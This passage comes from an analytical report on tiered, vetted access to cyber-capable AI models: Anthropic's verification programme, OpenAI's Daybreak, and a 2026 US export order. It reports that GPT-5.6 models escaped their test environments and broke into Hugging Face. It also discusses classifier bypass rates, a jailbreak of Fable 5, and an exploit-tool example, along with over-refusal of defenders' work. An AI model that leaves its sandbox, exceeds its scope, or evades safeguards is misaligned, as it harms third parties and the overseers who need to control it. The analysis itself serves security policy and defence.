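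- A company's own red team has to prove that the company takes security seriously, for example with a current ISO 27001 certificate (an international security standard) or a paid bug bounty programme at least 12 months old. It also names the team and its leader, gives its approximate size, and shows the team's skill through certifications, published work or a redacted test report.
- A testing firm needs one credential in its own name. It can be a recognised testing accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident response teams), authority to assign numbers in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities, or a recent credit in that catalogue for finding one.
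- A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, at least two certified testers, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.
- A government red team provides the same details about its people and skills as a company's team, but no proof of a wider security programme.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Submitting all the right documents doesn't guarantee approval.

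A penetration tester's request looks like an attacker's, so Anthropic checks that the organisation does this work professionally, rather than checking permission for each test. It also asks company and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test beforehand. The documents are good evidence that a team exists and is competent, but weaker evidence of what it will do on a given day.

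The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) adds some reasons for refusing an organisation that have little to do with its paperwork. Anthropic considers the laws where the organisation operates, the risk that the capability ends up elsewhere, and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to give up its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible, but applicants cannot tell from the list how much weight each one carries.

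Refused applicants can reapply after seven days. Organisations that apply for a higher tier but qualify only for a lower one get the lower tier while the review continues. In October, Anthropic aimed to answer all applicants within seven business days. Its current targets are faster for defenders and slower for testers.

### Keeping approved accounts secure

Each tier comes with security requirements, because checking the applicant achieves little if a thief can take over the account. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides the password. It also requires customers to replace their API keys at least every seven days. These are the secret codes that programs send to identify themselves to Claude, and anyone who copies one can pose as the customer.

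On 15 December 2026 the rules for Defense Access become stricter. The second proof must resist phishing. A physical security key does, because it won't work on a fake login page. Long-lived API keys also stop working. Anthropic recommends Workload Identity Federation instead, in which a program identifies itself through the customer's existing cloud account and receives a short-lived credential. Large companies often have such a system already, but a small organisation may have to rewrite its scripts.

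Red Team Access requires phishing-resistant login, company email accounts, devices under the organisation's control, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds single sign-on, which controls each person's access through one central account, and managed devices with malware protection. Applicants declare that they have these measures, and Anthropic's software enforces some of them by keeping a workspace inactive until its settings comply.

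Anthropic's instructions on API keys for the two higher tiers contradict each other. Anthropic tells applicants to replace their keys every seven days, but tells administrators to disable keys when they turn on access. A workspace becomes active only if its keys are disabled, which is the stricter requirement.

### Data retention and its exceptions

Anthropic also monitors approved users. Members must let the company store their data, by default for 30 days with Mythos models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company requires this because a sophisticated attacker can divide the work among many sessions and accounts, so that each request looks harmless by itself. Stolen credentials are hard to spot for the same reason. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) gives an example from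 Anthropic's September threat report, an operation against about 50 organisations in which one AI agent passed attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

This is a good argument for storing data for some time, but not for 30 days in particular. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic never claims detection needs exactly that long. It also notes that banks and other regulated businesses accepted the reasoning but could not use the models, because letting another company hold their data required notifying customers, changing contracts and meeting internal rules on sensitive material. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes Anthropic's admission that it had expected the policy to "pose real risks to our business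 success".

Organisations can avoid the retention requirement in two ways. The first is open to those that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models, who can use the programme without retention, but only for internal work. The second is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that Anthropic announced in September and opened as a public beta on 23 November.

With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, prompts and answers are stored in the customer's cloud storage and encrypted with the customer's keys. Software scans them for patterns across requests. When it finds one, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or answers, and the customer's security team investigates. According to Metz, Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot see the data behind it. Anthropic's staff therefore never read the conversations, which is what the banks wanted most.

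Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the beta covers requests through Anthropic's main programming interface, but not automatically uploaded files, batch job results or sessions with Anthropic's managed agents. The stored records are in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly, so an investigator probably has to rely on the alert and whatever other logs the organisation keeps.

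The design works best when the customer is the victim of the misuse. If a thief uses a bank's credentials, or the bank's AI agent starts breaking into systems it should leave alone, the bank's security team has a strong reason to act on the alert. But if the customer is a front company, or its managers approve of the misuse, the alert goes to the people responsible for it. Anthropic can withdraw access at any time, but it would have to judge the case without seeing what the user wrote. Organisations that use the system therefore need more careful vetting at the start, because Anthropic will learn less about them afterwards.

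The programme normally requires that a person can review automated warnings, but Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't support this. At the start of December, only Bedrock customers with a retention exemption could join. Under Anthropic's rules, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was still a future solution for the rest, although the beta already included Bedrock.

### Using Claude for clients

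Approval for a tier covers only an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Security firms work on other people's systems, so Anthropic has a separate approval for serving customers. This second approval depends on how much control the customer has over the model.

In a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude and check the results. The client receives finished work, such as a report or patched code, and never writes a prompt or sees the model's raw output. A constrained product is software, such as a scanner, that the client operates but cannot use to direct the model or read its raw output. Anthropic approves constrained products only for Defense Access and only with data retention. It does not yet accept applications for products that let clients write their own prompts.

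Each service or product needs its own application, which should take about a week. The firm explains how the service works, names a security contact and has a company officer sign off. If it starts serving clients without approval, Anthropic can remove it from the programme.

Under these rules, clients get some of the benefit without passing Anthropic's checks themselves. The firm must make sure that a client owns or operates the system, and Anthropic relies on the firm to do this properly. Anthropic also offers its own constrained product, Claude Security, which now runs on Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security.

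### Four applicants

A town water utility with one IT administrator can qualify for Defense Access. Anthropic's October announcement, published in Spanish in NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, includes municipal utilities of any size among the eligible infrastructure operators. The administrator applies for the utility, proves that it exists and should have an answer in two days. Once approved, she can use Claude to take apart a suspicious file or check whether a newly published flaw affects the utility's equipment. If she uses a Team plan, everybody on it gets the same access, including the billing office, because only the larger plans let an administrator choose who has it. From 15 December she also needs phishing-resistant login.

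The utility cannot get Red Team Access to test its defences by attacking them, because it has no testing team to name, no certified testers and perhaps no suitable plan. It can hire a testing firm, but that firm needs its own Red Team Access and approval to run a managed service. Even then, Claude might help the firm attack the office network but refuse to help test the controls that add chlorine to the water, if the classifiers count them as a high-risk safety system. Testing those controls would probably require a firm with Specialized Access.

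The application is even simpler for an independent bug hunter, who shows her passport and links to her public record of reported flaws. She gets Defense Access on an ordinary Pro plan, although Mythos costs extra there. Anthropic counts independent bug bounty work as internal use, even on someone else's software, as long as she has no client and follows the bounty programme's rules. With this access, she can analyse a suspected flaw and check that it is real.

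However, she cannot get help with developing exploits, even with a good record, because Red Team Access is closed to individuals. This could reduce her income, since companies tend to take a report more seriously when it includes a working demonstration. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL valued such demonstrations in Anthropic's own reports. If she founds a company to get around the rule, she falls into the next category of applicant.

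A penetration-testing firm registered eight months ago fails the smaller-firm route on the age of its registration alone. It would meet the age requirement in four months, and reapplying every seven days until then would not help. But the age rule applies only to firms without a stronger credential. If the firm reports a vulnerability and the CVE catalogue credits it by name, it has the evidence it needs immediately. While it waits, it may still get Defense Access. With approval for a managed service, it could then analyse malware for clients, but it could not sell penetration tests.

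The one-year rule makes it harder for criminals to set up a company just to apply. The credit in the catalogue is a weaker barrier, because it proves skill and one responsible disclosure but not honesty. An applicant could use Defense Access to find the flaw that later qualifies it for Red Team Access. Whether this is a serious gap depends on how closely Anthropic examines applicants who meet the written requirements, and Anthropic does not publish its rejection rates.

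The last applicant is a bank with 90 testers. It can easily supply evidence, since it has annual reports, certificates and a well-known team, but Red Team Access allows only 75 users. Every administrator of the bank's Claude account counts toward that limit, so with five administrators, only 70 testers can have Red Team Access and the other 20 must use Defense Access. If the bank exceeds the limit, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back within it. Anthropic treats each Claude account as a separate organisation, so the bank could submit a separate application for another of its accounts, but it is unclear whether Anthropic would grant the same team a second 75 places.

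This bank needs Specialized Access to test the systems that transfer money to other banks. That access is limited to 25 people and requires a review involving the US government, with no promised date. The bank also has to settle the question of data retention, through an exemption or Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. While it does this, 70 of its testers can work.

### How strong the barrier between tiers is

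In Anthropic's CyScenarioBench test, attacks succeeded in 34 of 50 attempts under Red Team Access and four of 50 under Defense Access. That difference is far too large to be luck, so the test is good evidence that the two tiers differ in practice. It is much less useful for estimating how often attacks succeed under Defense Access. Four successes in 50 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 19 per cent if the attempts were independent, but they weren't fully independent because there were only 10 different challenges.

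It would help to know which challenges the four successes came from. If they all came from one, the classifiers probably miss a specific kind of attack, such as one whose steps look like ordinary defence, and Anthropic could try to fix that. If they came from four different challenges, some attacks may get through by chance. A user with an 8 per cent chance each time would be more likely than not to succeed within nine tries. Those tries would leave a record of blocked requests, which is a reason for monitoring, but the test didn't measure whether anyone would notice them in time.

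The classifiers stopped the other 46 attempts, but only "at some point". The later an attack is stopped, the more the user is left with, from almost nothing at the first step to possibly a list of weaknesses and half an exploit at the last.

The test recorded no blocks under Red Team Access, either because the challenges contained none of the actions that Anthropic still forbids there or because the classifiers missed them. The first explanation is more likely, but if it is correct, the test provides no evidence about whether the remaining blocks work. ETV Bharat treats the model's success rate without any safeguards as the result for Specialized Access, which is not justified because Anthropic forbids some activities in that tier too.

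The results also cover only Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2, which members of every tier can use, scores 76.3 per cent on the same benchmark, so an attack that the classifiers miss may be more likely to succeed with that model.

### Blocks on legitimate work

Every challenge in the test was an attack, so every block under Defense Access was correct. A classifier that also stopped all malware analysis and half of all incident response could have produced the same 46 blocks. To measure how well the tier serves defenders, Anthropic would have to run a second set of tasks, all permitted, and count the blocks. For now, the company only warns approved users that some allowed work will still trigger refusals and blocks.

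The best available evidence comes from Fable, the public version. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic said requests went to the weaker model in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. According to an article on longform.social, early tests by security researchers suggested the cyber safeguards were broader than Anthropic's description implied. Both could be right. Most people never ask about security, so a classifier could interrupt nearly every security professional and still affect very few sessions.

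TecnoAndroid describes a typical false alarm under Fable 5.1. A user asked the model to log in to a cloud server, and the classifiers treated the request as high-risk and passed it to Opus 4.8, even though Fable had set up the account. An administrator might make such a request dozens of times a day.

In early testing of Fable 5.2, Anthropic recorded about 60 per cent fewer cyber blocks than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are just as robust. If both claims are true and users were asking for similar things, more than half of the earlier blocks stopped harmless requests. The classifiers in Defense Access are looser than Fable's, which should mean fewer false alarms for the same requests. But people who use Defense Access work on malware and security flaws, so far more of their legitimate requests look like attacks.

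## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber: identity checks at scale

OpenAI also wanted to stop blocking honest security work, but it began by checking the identities of large numbers of individual users. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and two months before Anthropic announced Glasswing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a scheme that let people do more once they had verified their identity, with a separate invitation-only route for those who needed a more permissive model.

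OpenAI expanded the programme on 14 April, a week after Glasswing began. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "in the business of picking winners and losers" in security. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's range of security products, and its two tiers of vetted access are called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

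### Two routes in

Individuals who are at least 18 and have a paid plan can apply through a page in ChatGPT. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, a company called Persona handles the verification, which includes a government ID, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Software can do much of this work, so these checks are easier to extend to thousands of people than a review of contracts and test reports.

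Passing the identity check does not guarantee approval. OpenAI also considers the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability "to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". In April, Help Net Security reported that OpenAI intended to use objective criteria so that legitimate defenders of any size could get access. A judgement about someone's value to the ecosystem is much less objective than an ID check, and it probably favours people who are already well known.

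Organisations apply from inside OpenAI's products. Any employee can start the application, but an administrator must submit it. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security skills, the work it wants to do and the account it will use. OpenAI describes these requirements only in general terms, whereas Anthropic lists the certificates and credentials it accepts. Governments have their own form. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users*, reports that OpenAI also restricts access for higher-risk organisations and jurisdictions.

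Individuals must secure their accounts before the identity check. They register at least two sign-in methods, including a physical security key, and save a set of recovery keys. OpenAI then signs them out everywhere and turns off passwords, codes sent by email or text message, and ordinary account recovery. It warns that people who lose all their keys may lose the account. OpenAI moved the deadline for existing members to get a physical key from 1 September to 1 October. Those who miss it can still use ChatGPT, but only with standard safeguards.

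According to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), organisations can instead declare that their single sign-on system already resists phishing. This spares a large company from enrolling every employee separately, but OpenAI has to trust the company's declaration.

Approval has no effect until an administrator switches Daybreak on for particular people or projects. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, also have to turn it on before a request. With earlier models, programs that did not specify a tier got the highest one their account allowed. From GPT-6.1 Terra onwards, they get standard safeguards, so an approved team's work has those safeguards by default.

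Approval does not exempt members from data retention either, and OpenAI's use of their data caused a dispute in the autumn. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that OpenAI told members it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models", even if they had opted out of sharing. Security researchers feared they would help train a competitor. Matin later said that members could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data only to prevent abuse. OpenAI had not made that distinction clear in its original notice.

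### What an identity check can establish

The ID check connects an account to a real person, and the physical key makes it likely that the same person is still using the account months later. This makes some misuse riskier, because someone who attacks a company from a verified account has given OpenAI their name and will find it harder to return under another one after a ban. These measures do much less against a person with a clean record and bad intentions, or an impostor who passes the ID check.

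An identity check also cannot show that a test is authorised, because permission is tied to a particular contract and set of systems. A penetration tester may have a client's permission until Friday and commit a crime by running the same command on Saturday. OpenAI relies largely on members' promises here, requiring them to agree to a policy that forbids work without permission or beyond it.

In its May announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. Its checks on individuals mostly address who the user is. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), published in June, describes a plan to collect identifiers for the systems that customers operate or protect. If OpenAI knew which addresses belonged to a bank, its safeguards could allow simulated attacks on those addresses and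 block attacks on any others. This would suit a bank's own testers. A consultancy with new clients every week would have to keep updating its list, and an independent bug hunter might not have a list to provide.

OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model from September, to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The general public therefore sits between these users and those the company trusts more.

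### Three levels in May

In May 2026 OpenAI offered three levels of access to GPT-5.5. Everyone could use the standard model. Verified defenders could use the same model with looser classifiers for tasks such as analysing malware, reviewing code and checking patches. A small group responsible for critical infrastructure could preview GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate variant for penetration testing and red teaming.

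OpenAI illustrated the differences with two requests about a published flaw in React Server Components, software used to build websites. In the first, the user asked for a working exploit with instructions. Standard GPT-5.5 either returned a warning or declined and offered safer help, such as a tool to check whether a system ran an affected version. At the middle level, the model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

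The user then asked the model to run the exploit on a live website. The middle level refused and offered to help find affected systems that the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed and wrote a program to attack the website, but demonstrated it by breaking into the test server on the user's own machine. The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers* also describes the compromised target as a test server. The example therefore shows a model preparing an attack on a live target, but not carrying it out.

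The user never says who owns the website. GPT-5.5-Cyber acted on the trust that OpenAI had placed in the user when approving the account.

OpenAI trained this first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less. It did not intend the model to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, and did not expect it to score higher on every security test. Verified defenders at the middle level therefore already had nearly the same capability, though they lacked permission for some kinds of work. OpenAI advised most of them to stay at that level.

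### From fewer refusals to greater skill

Within weeks, on 22 June, OpenAI released a full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber that was also better at security work. In OpenAI's own testing, it succeeded 39.5 per cent of the time on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits, compared with 25.95 per cent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found a smaller gain on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 per cent.

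On 10 August the company introduced the Blue and Red tiers, along with GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red customers. Many defenders had been running into high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI measured the difference with requests for advanced work such as linking several exploits together or getting around a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives these completion rates:

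| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference here because it removes only the safeguards outside the model, and GPT-5.6 Sol is itself trained to refuse such requests. As in Anthropic's test, every request was for work that the defensive tier does not cover, so the results do not show how well Blue works for malware analysis or incident response. With GPT-5.6-Cyber, as with Anthropic's Red Team Access, protection depends almost entirely on vetting and monitoring.

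One of the published examples is a request for a complete program that bypasses a Mac's password protection and decrypts the cookies stored by the Chrome browser. A thief could use these cookies to take over someone's online accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol refused. Red teams have legitimate uses for such a tool because they simulate real attacks.

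OpenAI's announcement lists two areas where GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the new GPT-5.6-Cyber, although Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that the new model beat OpenAI's other models at all tasks. The first was finding flaws and writing them up, since GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. The second was the standard setting of a difficult test of browser exploits. In August, a team limited to Blue could therefore still have the better model for some defensive work.

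GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, mostly ended that advantage. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI says the model outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, even when Astra does not refuse. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that OpenAI researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox and to develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, instead calls the 948 "potential issues" and puts the cost of the Linux work at $1.2 million, which is about $1,270 per item.

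In the summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models escaped from their test environments and broke into part of Hugging Face. Customers who hire a red team do not want its AI to enter other organisations' networks, so OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber in a simulation of that incident. In a test, the model stayed within its assigned scope 99.93 per cent of the time, compared with 94.49 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

That is a large improvement, although the model may do better in a test that resembles its training than in a customer's network. It also solves only part of the authorisation problem. Keeping strictly to the scope it receives makes a model safer for an honest tester to use, but doesn't stop a criminal from setting a scope that includes systems they have no permission to test.

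### Who can use the newest models

OpenAI became more cautious as its general models improved. In August it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra's cyber capability was "Critical", the highest level in its framework for dangerous abilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation done with OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. When OpenAI released Astra in September, it did not make all of the model's cyber functions equally accessible, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

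By the end of November, the two tiers gave access to quite different sets of models:

| Models | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
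| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

Blue users get the same safeguards on Astra as the general public, unless their organisation also has Red approval.

Individuals lose most from this arrangement. In August, OpenAI said that both tiers were open to approved individuals and organisations. By November, individuals could apply only for Blue, although a few might have Red as an exception. A freelance researcher can therefore submit a passport, buy a security key and pass every check, and still get no extra help from OpenAI's newest models. Matin's objection to picking winners and losers fits the April programme better than the November one.

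There is a reasonable case for the stricter rule if Astra can do far more damage than GPT-5.6 Sol, since the same proof of identity should not necessarily give access to both. But TechCrunch reports that some researchers think the limits on Blue leave them worse equipped than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Fewer refusals on an older model would help defenders little if attackers already have something similar.

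GPT-6 Cyber has additional conditions. Red customers need separate approval, and their requests must come from internet addresses on an agreed list, which makes a stolen key less useful elsewhere. OpenAI also monitors for rule-breaking by the model itself, and the model checks in with the company more often during high-risk work. These measures can catch some of the misuse that an identity check misses, but only after the user has gained access.

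An organisation also benefits from applying before it needs access. Alex Goller of Illumio, a security company, told Infosecurity Magazine that Hugging Face's staff could not use frontier models while they dealt with the break-in by OpenAI's models. He thinks Blue fixes this problem. It does so for organisations already approved when an attack begins, but others would have to apply during the emergency.

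### How many defenders the programme reaches

OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA, which cites TechCrunch's coverage. The figure is consistent with April's target for individuals, but it is inexact and does not separate Blue from Red. It is also hard to compare with Glasswing's figure of about 200, because one member organisation may have hundreds of engineers using the model.

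Other defenders benefit through security companies. The Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which began in June, lets firms such as Cisco, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare use GPT-5.5 with looser safeguards in their products and services. The partners keep direct control of the model and pass the results to their customers. Ordinary Daybreak members may test a client's systems with permission, but they may not pass their access on to the client or build it into a product.

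OpenAI has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months. OpenAI's *Daybreak* invites state and local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to register. Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*, adds that the offer includes training and technical support, which small organisations may need more than the model. The $1 billion is ten times Anthropic's original $100 million for Glasswing, but both companies set the price of the access they are giving away, so the totals are a poor measure of what either is spending.

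For open-source software, OpenAI pays for people as well as computing. Its Patch the Planet project, founded with the security firm Trail of Bits, sends researchers to work with maintainers. The researchers remove false and duplicate reports and test patches before a maintainer sees them. By OpenAI's count, the project has examined 65 codebases, raised 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458. The accepted patches equal 24 per cent of the issues raised, twice the share of reported flaws patched in Anthropic's open-source scans, even though OpenAI's total includes issues that nobody has yet validated.

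The comparison is somewhat biased in OpenAI's favor because its projects agreed to take part, whereas many of Anthropic's reports went to maintainers who had not asked for them. Still, one would expect this difference if maintainers' time is the main shortage. The curl project, whose maintainer rejected many of Anthropic's findings, was among the first to join.

### A near-equal model within weeks

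OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing. The UK's AI Security Institute tested both companies' models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten runs, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three of ten. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on single expert-level tasks.

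With only ten runs each, a difference of one run could easily be chance, so the test cannot show which model was better. But Mythos was no longer the only model capable of such an attack. Schneier's claim that Mythos had no special advantage is therefore easier to defend when Mythos is compared with GPT-5.5 than with the models before it.

This greatly reduced the benefit of Anthropic restricting Mythos to a few dozen organisations. A criminal who could not get Mythos could open an ordinary account and try to bypass GPT-5.5's safeguards, or apply for OpenAI's trusted access under false pretences. Once two companies have similar models, an attacker needs to get past only the weaker set of safeguards. Anthropic's restriction still closed off one route, but OpenAI's classifiers and identity checks mattered at least as much.

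The restriction also hurt defenders less, because a hospital or software company that Anthropic had not invited could apply to OpenAI instead. But it became more expensive for Anthropic, since those organisations might become long-term OpenAI customers. Either company can lose business by being more careful than the other, so neither can keep a capability scarce for long on its own.

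## The US order of June 2026 and access outside the United States

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government barred every foreign national from using them. Anthropic had already chosen which organisations to trust with its Mythos models, including some in more than 15 countries, and the order overrode those choices in a single evening.

### Eighteen days

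The Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology, issued the order in a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person in any country, including its own foreign employees in the United States. "Foreign" meant people who were neither US citizens nor lawful residents, and organisations not incorporated in the United States.

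*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore turned both models off for everyone, including the Americans it could otherwise have kept serving. Its other models kept running.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
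| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce approves a list of organisations | No customers | More than 100 US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce ends the licence requirement | The general public, from 1 July | Approved US organisations |

The letter of 26 June exempted the organisations on its list and their foreign employees. A listed American bank could therefore let an Indian engineer use Mythos 5, but a bank in India could not use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Many of the approved organisations were Fortune 500 companies, according to a source in ARY News' *US allows Anthropic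 to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026).

Four days later, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide, but Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, domestic and foreign. After that, Anthropic apparently kept Mythos 5 from foreign partners because of these talks, not because of a licence requirement.

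OpenAI limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6, without an export order. It released the model first to government-approved partners, at the government's request (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The request had much the same effect as an order on defenders who were not among those partners.

### What worried the government

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). According to Anthropic, the jailbreak got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios reports that the administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

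Anthropic replied that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. It then gave the same exploit task to eight other models. All eight succeeded, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If these results are right, turning off Fable 5 did little to stop attackers from doing what the Amazon report described. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but it named the models, so anyone with the report could repeat them.

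The government could still have seen the jailbreak as a warning. Outsiders had found a gap within days of the release, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company said its monitoring would catch such an attack quickly. The government's concern about a harmless gap should therefore depend on how much it trusts that monitoring.

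US officials were also worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026). Engadget gives no details, but such access would be much more serious than the jailbreak because Mythos has fewer safeguards.

The two models came back under different conditions, which fit these two concerns. The government approved Mythos 5 users by name. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

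There was no agreed way to decide whether a jailbreak was serious enough to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure. The scores could settle a dispute between a developer and a government only if an independent body assigned them.

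### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department cited two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

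The second provision concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country, which Mayer Brown considers unprecedented. A worldwide rule makes it harder for a Chinese agency to use a front company in a third country, but it also excludes every hospital and bank in those countries.

It is unclear whether Anthropic exports anything at all when someone abroad uses its model. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, while the weights stay where they are. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power.

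Commerce could argue that providing a model's answers amounts to transferring the model itself, because a competitor can collect a huge number of answers and train another model on them, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The rules do not treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it, so it would be odd to treat a model's answers more strictly.

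On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement a week later. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

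The legal position is almost the reverse for weights. Giving a foreigner a copy of secret weights is probably an export, because the weights are the technology itself. But the export rules exempt software that is already widely available, so a developer that has published its weights may have a good defence.

### Losing a model overnight

Fable 5 was a hosted model, so Anthropic could end all use of it in an evening by refusing requests. If the weights had been published, even a lawful order could have stopped the developer from distributing more copies but could not have recalled the existing ones. Hosting is therefore safer when a criminal is using the model, but riskier for a hospital that depends on it.

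Few partners can have built much on Mythos 5, which had been available for only three days. Many still had its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which the letter did not name, so for them the order mainly delayed an upgrade. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that several companies told Bloomberg they could still use an older version, and that Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos confirmed this publicly.

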